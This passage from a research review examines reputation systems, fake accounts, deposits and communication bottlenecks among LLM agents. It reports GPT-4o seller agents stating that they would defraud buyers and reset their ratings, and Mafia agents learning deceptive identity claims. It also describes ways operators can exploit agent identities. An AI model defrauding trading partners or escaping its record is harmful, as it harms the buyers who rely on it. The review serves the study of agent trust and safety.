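With $a=0$, the only solution is $m=1$. With $a=0.2$, $m$ is 0.17. The number of colluders does not appear in the equation, so adding fake accounts has no effect unless honest agents trust them.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a proof that no useful reputation formula can fully resist fake accounts if it treats all accounts alike. EigenTrust treats its starting peers differently from other accounts, but this makes it depend on the designers choosing those peers well. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) object that the starting peers gain reputation at everyone else's expense.

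Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with 63 good peers, including three starting peers. Formulas computed trust, software chose download sources, and messages had no cap. When malicious peers acted independently and made up as much as 70 per cent of the network, about 10 per cent of downloads were fake, compared with the 5 per cent that good peers' mistakes alone would have produced.

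The algorithm is weaker when attackers take different roles. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that it resisted three kinds of coalition but did poorly against one that combined two types of malicious peer. Kamvar and colleagues describe such an attack, in which some peers upload only genuine files and pass the reputation they earn to others that upload fakes.

New peers start with a reputation of zero, and the software reserves 10 per cent of requests for peers at that level. This gives honest newcomers a chance, but fake accounts can crowd them out. If two honest newcomers share the reserve equally with 18 fakes, each receives one request in 200.

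EigenTrust can also use many messages. In a network of 1,000 peers, reputations settled after fewer than ten exchanges. If each of the twenty agents in the running example has rated five others, one exchange takes 100 messages. Ten exchanges would take 1,000 messages, or 50 rounds. A central server would need 20 messages, if each message could hold all of one agent's ratings. Preliminary simulations by Kamvar and colleagues suggest that the algorithm works about as well when peers report only some of their ratings.

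A secure version without a server needs more traffic, because several peers calculate each reputation and whoever looks it up takes a majority vote. Colluders can still influence that vote if they make up over 40 per cent of the network.

### One manipulator among fifty agents

Manipulators can also succeed by becoming the main topic of conversation. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Reputation Game Simulation, in which 50 agents gossip about one another's honesty for 300 rounds. Each agent starts exactly one conversation a round but can take part in any number that others start. Agents choose their partners and topics. About half the conversations are private exchanges, and the rest are broadcasts to one or more listeners.

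The agents do not use language models. They store trust as beta counts and give less weight to a message if it is surprising or its speaker has a poor reputation. One lie in ten comes with a sign that it is a lie.

The manipulator never tells the truth. It broadcasts praise of itself, mainly to agents it considers honest, and privately flatters agents it considers dishonest, who then tend to speak well of it. Its broadcasts reach five or six agents on average, compared with about three for an ordinary agent.

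The manipulator's success depended on how the other agents chose topics. When they preferred to discuss agents they had already heard a lot about, the manipulator dominated their attention. In networks with tight local groups and short paths between them, its reputation often exceeded 0.95. An equally dishonest agent without this strategy typically had a reputation of about 0.4.

When the other agents chose topics at random, the manipulator stayed at the centre of the network, but its reputation fell to about 0.1. Kainz and colleagues explain that the agents learned more about one another, which gave them other sources to trust. Average trust in the manipulator fell even when only a quarter of the agents chose topics at random, and the agents who did so benefited most.

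Changing the topic takes no extra messages, which makes this defence attractive under a cap. However, the simulation had only one manipulator with one account. If agents chose topics at random from a list full of fake accounts, they would waste much of their attention on the fakes.

### Making newcomers pay

In a group of twenty, a defector that cheats each partner once runs out of victims after 19 rounds, but it never runs out if it can keep changing its name. One remedy is to make every newcomer do a favour before it receives any help. Suppose a favour takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 2. A defector then loses 1 point on the favour and gains 2 by cheating, a net gain of 1 over two rounds, while a cooperator in a stable pair gains 2. In a long game, one unreturned favour is enough to make cooperating more rewarding than cheating whenever a favour gives the recipient more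 than it takes from the helper.

Requiring a favour from newcomers takes no extra messages if the new partner receives it. But honest newcomers also have to do these favours, and an established agent could collect them and then drop the newcomers. Hu and colleagues report a result by Friedman and Resnick that, when new names are free, no equilibrium does better than making newcomers pay their dues.

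A deposit can discourage cheating without relying on a long record. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits in ten-round games with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Sellers had a fixed budget for stock. Buyers saw the sellers' ratings before choosing what to buy, and relied on the language model to decide whom to trust. Traders did not exchange messages in the main comparison.

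A seller earned $4 on a high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high-quality. It could also discard its ratings and re-enter the market. When the experimenters asked sellers whether they would do this, 63 per cent of answers were yes. Every seller said it would cheat in a final round. These answers show willingness rather than behaviour. In the question about re-entry, the experimenters also told sellers that they had many bad reviews for fraud, whatever their actual record.

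In the version with deposits, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which a cheated buyer could win by paying $1 to challenge the sale. If buyers challenge with probability $p$, cheating on such a claim earns $6-8p$ on average, which is less than the honest profit of $4 if $p$ exceeds one quarter. Each challenge takes one action, and no other buyer needs to hear about it.

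Deposits reduced fraudulent sales from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per game, and both sellers and buyers earned more. But every product on offer sold in every condition, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings. The experiment therefore supports deposits but doesn't show how well ratings work when buyers can be selective. Deposits helped less when sellers could communicate and the experimenters posted news of a price war, with fraudulent sales falling only from 9.8 to 8.0.

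### Do LLM agents have a lasting identity?

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is structurally unsuited to LLM agents. A rating belongs to a name or account, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, tools and memory, any of which its operator can replace. They describe three ways to exploit this:

- An operator earns a good record with one model or prompt, then quietly switches to another.
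- It abandons a damaged name and starts an identical agent under a new one.
- Someone copies a trusted agent's behaviour, modifies the copy, and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

They also argue that punishment cannot work on AI agents as it does on people. A bad rating does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, and an operator can erase any memory of the punishment.

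The argument about switching is strong, especially under a cap. In the earlier example of forgetting, trust in a formerly perfect partner fell below 0.50 only after seven bad answers. At one query every 20 rounds, that would take about 140 rounds.

The argument about punishment is weaker. An agent can respond to its reputation without changing its weights, as long as the program shows it the record and it has a reason to care about future payoffs. Agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* cooperated much more when others could read gossip about them. An operator that loses customers because of a bad agent also has a reason to fix or replace it.

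Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works when someone can identify them. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, and impossible for agents that no one controls. They attribute RepuNet's success to stable identities and the absence of manipulation, neither of which an open network guarantees.

Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change resets its reputation, and monitoring its actions so that software can stop it if it misbehaves. Each reset would discard observations that are hard to replace when communication is capped. In the earlier example, an agent needed about eight observations to recognise a reliable partner, and it would have to start again every time that partner changed. If small prompt edits counted as changes, records might never grow long enough to be useful. Hu and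 colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how large a change should be to trigger a reset.

### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when reputation can still work if agents can abandon their identities. In their mathematical model, an agent with a higher score and a longer record attracts more business, $v$. An honest agent keeps a fraction $f$ of $v$ as a fee each period. A cheat takes a larger fraction $\theta$ once, pays a re-entry cost, and starts again with little business. The agent values income in the next period at $\beta$ times the same income now.

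If reputation changes very slowly, staying honest is worth $fv/(1-\beta)$. Cheating is worth $\theta v$ plus an amount that does not depend on $v$. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting if

$$\theta>\frac{f}{1-\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the fee is 6 per cent, a cheat can take 70 per cent, and $\beta$ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.6, so the condition holds. If re-entry costs $5 and a new identity attracts $1 of business a period, the two choices compare as follows:

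| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $18.00 | $16.54 |
| $100 | $60.00 | $65.54 |

The agent stays honest until its reputation brings in about $45 a period, and then it cheats. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the right-hand side rises to 1.2, and a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. Gatta and colleagues note that $\beta$ is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. A cap on queries that makes customers rarer could therefore make well-regarded agents more likely to cheat.

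Their numerical results also show that cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when a cheater must restart from nothing than when it keeps part of its old record. Losing a valuable record is a punishment, so a new identity helps only an agent whose record is worth less than having none. Deposits generally reduce cheating further, but they tie up honest agents' money and give those agents less reason to invest in quality.

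### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to give agents reputations they can carry between markets. It stores records on blockchains, which are public databases that no single company controls, and has operated on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. One registry gives agents identities and another collects ratings. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use in May 2026. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the account that owns it, but can open another account to do so. The standard leaves users to decide how to combine ratings.

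Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its use on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They removed ratings from reviewers whose behaviour suggested coordinated fake accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
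| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings in their current form cannot serve as a signal of trust. Limiting each account to one rating would not help much, because opening another account costs so little.

*AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing that over 98 per cent of ratings on these blockchains have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. One top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive, although colluders could pay one another and recover most of the money.

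*AgentValve* proposes a system for authorising payments in which honest agents limit how much trust they extend to others. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts that vouch for one another, but this does not raise the limit honest agents have set for the whole group.

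## Information bottlenecks in inboxes, group discussion and networks

A group can stay uninformed even when nobody lies. Suppose agent 3 has seen agent 9 give several bad answers and wants to warn agent 4. Agent 3 must put the useful part of what it knows into a message. Agent 4 must read the message, remember it until it next considers agent 9, and draw the right conclusion. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the warning works only 41 per cent of the time.

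### What to send under a token budget

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen gave teams of agents a budget of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens for all the messages in a case, and the program withheld any message that was too long. The agents ran mainly on the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. They shared a goal, could not choose partners and kept no trust scores. In most tests they chose which facts to send, and software copied those facts so that no agent could misstate them.

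Some messages cannot carry the necessary information however carefully an agent writes them. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent honestly reports a 50 per cent chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates gives them no new information, so they need to share the connector types to find out whether they match. In a harder version that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the underlying facts gave it in all 60.

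Probabilities are enough when the agents' private observations are independent of one another once the truth is known. Even then, the reader must correct for any evidence the agents share:

$$\text{logit}\,P=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{logit}\,P_i-(n-1)\,\text{logit}\,P_{\text{public}},$$

where logit means the logarithm of the odds, $P_i$ is agent $i$'s estimate and $P_{\text{public}}$ is the estimate from the shared evidence alone.

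Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or healthy. A public inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time finds it faulty. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three sensors show a healthy machine. Each agent combines the inspection with its own reading and reports a 56 per cent chance of a fault. Adding up their log odds without the correction gives 68 per cent, because the inspection is counted three times. Counting it once gives the correct answer, 19 per cent. Trust scores from agents that all saw the same failure need the same correction.

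Chu and Shen also tested whether agents send the right facts. One agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry mattered. In theory, an agent holding the 64-entry manual may have to send 64 bits if it doesn't know the question. If the other agent asks first, six bits identify the entry and one bit answers. With a budget of 64 tokens, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases for both Qwen models, compared with 74 when software sent as many entries as would fit. When the models picked the entries without knowing the question, they were right in 66 and 69 cases. They sent an average of 2.8 and 4.9 entries, although seven would have fitted, partly because their instructions suggested no more than five.

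The advantage of asking disappeared when the whole manual fitted into the budget, which happened at 1,024 tokens, and also at 64 tokens when software wrote the manual in a compact code. Asking also took three model calls instead of one, and it works only if the agent asks. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with this method than without it.

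How a team divides its budget also affects its accuracy. In the connector task, when agents spoke in turn under the 64-token budget, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of 60 cases right. The first speaker had 21 tokens, enough for its three relevant facts, but a planning guide set a maximum of two. Every wrong answer followed a discussion that had left out a necessary fact.

### Reading and remembering

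A good message still has to compete for the recipient's attention. The inbox model of Sreedhar and colleagues caps both reading and memory:

$$|A_t|\le b,\qquad \ell(K_{t+1})\le C.$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of up to $b$ messages that an agent reads at step $t$, $K_{t+1}$ is the context of up to $C$ tokens that it keeps afterwards, and $\ell$ counts tokens. The agent uses one rule to choose what to read and another to choose what to keep, whereas in the routing systems described earlier, software controls whose messages reach it.

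To test the memory cap, Sreedhar and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra organise between 2 and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, the agent had to propose new times for one meeting picked at random. With 20 negotiations in progress, an agent that forgot its oldest messages proposed times that invitees had already rejected in 97 per cent of cases. Other memory rules with the same cap did better:

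| What the agent keeps | Proposals that repeat a rejected time |
|---|---|
| The newest messages | 97% |
| The most recently active conversations, whole | 80% |
| Conversations the model chooses | 58% |
| Everything (no cap) | about 11% |

Keeping everything took 10.5 times as many tokens as retrieving only the relevant conversation. With two meetings, all the rules performed similarly. The results depended on the wording of the instructions, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

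Agents that received invitations had to remember promises scattered across many conversations. Even with every earlier reply in view, in 60 to 69 per cent of cases they offered times they had already promised to someone else. A short list of promised times reduced this to 28 per cent when they had 20 invitations. So a small record in the right form can be more useful than a complete history. The beta system's counts of good and bad answers are similarly compact.

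Sreedhar and colleagues then tested the reading cap in societies of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents. One agent had to find ten of the 24 agents that shared a particular private interest. The experimenters set spam high enough that agents reading messages in order of arrival would never see the request. When agents first read messages carrying a refundable deposit, the searcher still found about 60 per cent of the relevant agents at every size, provided it could use a directory or a matching service. The agents made no trust judgements about senders. To save computing, agents with identical inputs could share one model response, so the largest test did not involve 16,000 independent decisions.

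Deposits help only if spammers are unwilling to pay them. An attacker that matched the required deposit returned the inbox to first-come, first-served order, and one that paid double prevented any genuine requests from being read.

The best rule for choosing which messages to read also depends on how many the agent can read. In another test, an agent received 32 messages, nine of which carried deposits, including the one it needed and eight irrelevant ones. An agent that can read 16 messages can read all nine. If it can read only four, and the nine are in random order, it has a 44 per cent chance of reading the right one. Letting the model choose from one-line descriptions raised the success rate with four reads to 77 per cent, but used nearly five times as many tokens as reading only the right message.

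### Messages that pass through several inboxes

These losses multiply when agents forward requests. Sreedhar and colleagues compared direct search, where the searcher itself contacts likely matches, with forwarded search, where each recipient passes the request to some of its contacts. They used a real email network with 1,005 members and heavy spam. Some agents read messages with deposits first, and the rest read messages in order of arrival. The table shows how many relevant agents each search found, as a percentage of the number found when every agent read messages with deposits first.

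| Agents that give priority to deposits | Direct search | Forwarded search | Prediction for 3.7 inboxes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 42 | 5 | 8 |
| 75% | 73 | 28 | 34 |

The last column is calculated from the number of inboxes a forwarded request passed through, which averaged 3.7 when every agent gave priority to deposits. If half the agents can find a request among the spam, the chance that 3.7 in a row do so is $0.5^{3.7}$, or about 8 per cent. The calculation ignores that a request can reach the same agent by several routes, but it comes close to the results. Partial adoption therefore harmed forwarded search far more than direct search.

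Forwarding can lose little information if agents read the messages. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents rewrite a message containing twelve facts six times in a row, with no cap on its length. A strong commercial model preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format tested, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61 and 82 per cent. When Zeng replaced one name with a false one halfway through the small model's rewrites, the false name survived to the end in 83 to 100 per cent of cases. Agents may likewise pass on a false accusation intact, so accurate forwarding does not protect a reputation from lies.

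Groups can sometimes tolerate missing messages. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) spread 16 clues among several workers, which reported them to a final decision maker. Software assigned the clues and checked the reports. The decision maker was right 26 per cent of the time when it received 36 per cent of the decisive clues, 96 per cent of the time with 76 per cent of them, and always with all of them. Han notes that a stronger model cannot infer evidence it never receives. With every clue available, a system built on the small Llama 3.1 8B was right 58 percentage points more often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B working without the clue-sharing procedure.

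### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

However, an agent can receive all the evidence and still answer incorrectly. Chu and Shen used the compact code to fit a manual of 1,024 entries into 256 tokens. The larger Qwen model received the whole manual but, with its reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they raised the cap to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The reasoning cap had caused the errors, so a larger message budget would not have helped.

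Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, divide such failures into three stages: the sender may leave out something useful, the receiver may fail to take it in, or the receiver may understand it but still choose the wrong action. In their main tests, a large Qwen model sent a short message to a smaller one that could see only part of the task. On ContextBench, which tests whether a model can find the relevant part of a software project, the message raised accuracy from 63.3 to 77.5 per cent, while giving the smaller model the sender's full context lowered it to 29.4 per cent. On ToolSandbox, where the smaller model already had most of what it needed, the message lowered accuracy from 88.9 to 65.3 per cent.

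So a message helps only if the information it adds outweighs the distraction it causes. In the running example, agent 4 might do better to skip a long report about a partner it has already tested twenty times.

### Group discussions that leave out private facts

In a discussion, agents must also realise that they know something the others don't. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles, in which everyone knows the facts that favour a wrong answer, but the facts that favour the right one are split among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado) tested groups running on 15 models on 65 such tasks. The groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent. Discussion improved on the agents' initial answers but did not reliably bring out private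 facts.

The difficulty may be worse when large groups attempt hard tasks. On the hardest tasks in *SILO-BENCH* (2026), groups of more than 50 agents never succeeded, even though the agents communicated actively.

When summarising a discussion, keeping facts that only one agent mentioned can help if the useful facts are privately held, but may not help otherwise. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested this by having software state every fact and then limiting how much of the discussion a final decision maker could see. On the hidden-profile tasks of Li, Naito and Shirado, where the useful facts are privately held, Qwen2.5-7B reached 88 per cent accuracy when the rarest facts were kept and 22 per cent when the earliest were kept. When Imel and colleagues varied who held the useful and misleading facts, keeping the rarest ones did no better than choosing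 at random (64.0 and 64.5 per cent).

The decision maker also gave more weight to facts labelled with several agents' names. The experimenters had given the same fact to all four agents, so the extra names added no evidence. In the usual hidden-profile arrangement, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

In discussions where the agents spoke freely, no memory rule beat the others. The full transcript led to worse decisions than no notes, which suggests that the agents had left most of the useful facts unsaid.

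### Talking among hidden opponents

Group discussion is even harder when some speakers want it to fail. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, studied such discussions in 7,416 games of Mafia, with 8 to 100 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. A few players are mafia and know one another, while the rest are citizens who know only their own role. Each day, every player can make a public statement of up to 80 words, and then all players vote to eliminate one player. Each night, the mafia eliminate a citizen. Agents judged for themselves whom to trust and rewrote their strategy notes between games.

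Huang and Xiao compared four arrangements. In a broadcast, all players write their statements at once and then read everyone's. In turn-taking, each speaker sees what earlier speakers wrote. In silence, players see only the record of votes and eliminations. Under a reading cap, each player sees a random sample of $k$ statements a day.

The researchers needed a measure that works for groups of different sizes. If $m$ of the $n$ living players are mafia, a blind vote eliminates one of them with probability $m/n$. The tilt $\theta$ measures how far the real probability $q$ departs from this:

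$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{m}{n-m}+\theta.$$

A tilt of zero means the group finds mafia no more often than blind voting would. A positive tilt favours the citizens, and a negative tilt means citizens eliminate one another more often than chance predicts. With 5 mafia among 46 players, for example, a blind vote succeeds 10.9 per cent of the time. A tilt of 0.62 multiplies the odds by 1.86 and raises the success rate to 18.5 per cent. Small differences add up over many votes.

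Broadcast beat silence in all nine combinations of group size (8 to 46 players) and number of mafia. The difference in tilt ranged from 0.35 to 1.05. With 46 players it was 0.62, and the citizens won 70 per cent of games with broadcast and 29 per cent in silence.

Turn-taking lost most of this benefit, although players could make just as many statements. It beat silence in only three of the nine combinations. One reason is that mafia could imitate earlier speakers. In the first games, mafia claimed to be citizens 2 per cent of the time when they had heard no one else do so, and 39 per cent of the time when they had heard three such claims. Later speakers also focused on whoever spoke first, usually a citizen. Lopsided votes were about as common as under broadcast, but they went against mafia only 1.08 times as often as expected by chance, compared with 2.53 times.

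Broadcast succeeded early on partly because the model tended to claim to be a citizen only when it was one. In the agents' first broadcast games, 91 per cent of citizens made this claim, compared with 30 per cent of mafia. In a game with 13 citizens and 3 mafia, those rates would leave about one citizen and two mafia who had not made it. This helped first-day votes find mafia three times as often as chance. But the agents learned from their own notes to stop making the claim, and within two or three games only 21 per cent of citizens still did so. The claim then became much less useful for identifying mafia, though broadcast kept an advantage over silence.

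### Eight statements a day

Huang and Xiao tested reading caps of 8 and 12 statements with 70 players, 6 of them mafia, in 40 games per condition.

| | Silence | 8 statements | 12 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | −0.07 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Citizens' wins | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Reading eight statements was worse than silence, with a difference in tilt of −0.47 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.71 to −0.23). On the first day, these tilts would mean finding mafia 5.2 per cent of the time with eight statements and 8.0 per cent in silence. The result for twelve statements is unclear because the tilt was lower than in silence, but the citizens won slightly more games.

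At 46 players, the same caps gave better results than silence on average, though neither difference was statistically clear. The value of limited talk did fall by about 0.7 on the tilt scale between 46 and 70 players under both caps.

Small samples may explain some of this. A citizen who reads eight of the other 69 players' statements has a 46 per cent chance of reading none from the mafia, compared with 36 per cent in the smaller game. Citizens also read different statements, so they may suspect different people. The mafia already know one another's roles and don't need the discussion to coordinate. This would explain why reading eight statements helps little, but not why it does harm. Perhaps citizens infer too much from the few statements they see. Huang and Xiao did not test this, though they found the deficit was largest in the first ten days, before the transcripts grew long.

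Huang and Xiao decline to propose a rule for how many statements a group of a given size needs. When they varied the cap for agents with fixed notes, three of six group sizes never rose above the level of blind voting, and the other three did so at about five to seven statements a day. They could not tell from the data whether the necessary number stays constant or grows with group size, its square root or the number of mafia. Each 70-player condition also followed only one society through its 40 games, so another society might have developed differently.

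The researchers also could not remove the cap in large groups. At 100 players, a surviving agent that read 20 statements a day filled its 200,000-token context window by day 38. They estimated that reading everything would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

The discussion can also lose evidence when the agent that holds it dies. In some games with 26 players, one citizen was a detective who privately learned another player's true role each night. With everyone knowing whom to trust, this should have raised the citizens' win rate from 61 to 77 per cent. They won 65 per cent of games, too small a gain to rule out chance. Detectives who revealed themselves died the following night in 40 of 46 cases.

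### Watching instead of talking

Agents can learn about one another without messages if they can see what others do. Ilami and Heydari gave groups of ten agents a fixed number of observation links, from none to all 90 possible. The researchers placed the links, and agents could not choose partners or talk. Every agent also saw an anonymous summary of the previous round. All the agents ran on the same small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and used no trust formula.

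The researchers ran each of six games 12 times under each link budget, with 20 rounds per run. In three games, individual and group interests broadly align. In the other three, individuals gain by letting others contribute or by crowding a shared resource. The table shows the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. Higher totals are better, but they can't be compared across games.

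| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a better option | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Choosing whether to go to a bar that may be crowded | 192 | 125 |

More observation generally helped in the first two games and hurt in the last three. The rise in the stag hunt was not statistically significant. The pattern was not smooth in any game, so each extra link did not necessarily have the same effect.

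The harm is clearest in the public goods game. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. A contributed token returned half a token to the agent but created five for the group. The payoffs imply that agents contributed about 66 per cent of their tokens with no links and 29 per cent with all possible links, after the same discounting of later rounds. Ilami and Heydari found that agents moved their contributions towards those of the agents they observed. This mostly spread low contributions, though in principle it could have spread generosity. In the bar game, agents moved away from what they had observed, as expected when everyone wants to avoid a crowd.

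### Two groups joined by a bridge

Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of links at 40 and changed only their arrangement. The arrangement made little difference in the first three games but mattered in the last three:

| Game | One or more hubs | Equal links | Well mixed | Two groups joined by a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
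| Crowded bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

Two groups joined by a bridge had the lowest payoff each time, 13 to 33 per cent below the best arrangement. With a threshold, though, they did only slightly worse than agents with equal numbers of links. The researchers imposed this division, but agents that settle into cliques may create a similar one themselves.

Ilami and Heydari suggest that when harmful behaviour spreads through observation, a bottleneck between groups concentrates the harm instead of containing it. The divided network has as many links as the others, but most of them are inside the two groups. Agents keep watching the same few neighbours, who are also watching them, so a fall in contributions can reinforce itself. They see little from the other group that might correct it.

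In evolutionary models, tight clusters often protect cooperation because cooperators in a cluster earn more and others copy the most successful agents. Ilami and Heydari's agents could not see one another's payoffs, which makes it harder for others to identify and copy a successful cluster. Their explanation is uncertain because the four networks differed in several ways at once.

Hubs did best in all three games where the arrangement mattered, but a hub that spreads a helpful habit may also spread a mistaken opinion when a group is trying to work out the truth. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents could follow a prominent hub so closely that the group amounted to only a few independent sources. When every agent had the same number of links, the effective number of sources stayed at 12.

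### Why more information has opposite effects

Full broadcast helped in Mafia because the citizens shared a goal and lacked the information to reach it, but observation did damage in the public goods game. Every agent there already knew the rules and could have contributed without seeing anyone. The links showed agents that others were contributing little, which made it more tempting to do the same. The agents acted on this evidence, and the group ended up poorer. Wider gossip helped Wu's agents in Harvest, where a bad reputation directly reduced an agent's reward, a penalty that Ilami and Heydari's links did not carry.

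The effect of group size also depends on whether a larger group has more evidence to combine, which varies by task. Deposits worked as well with 16,000 agents as with 1,000 because each agent received a similar amount of traffic and the searcher always needed the same ten matches. In Mafia, more players produce more statements, so a cap of eight covers 18 per cent of the others' statements at 46 players but 12 per cent at 70.

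Raising a cap should therefore help when agents want the same outcome, lack facts that others hold, and can use those facts. Chu and Shen's lookup task meets all three conditions, and a larger budget removed the errors in it. In the running example, agent 4 would probably benefit from a second query per round if it used that query to ask a reliable peer about agent 9. It might not benefit from seeing how often the other nineteen agents refuse to help, and the group would be worse off if agent 4 copied their refusals.
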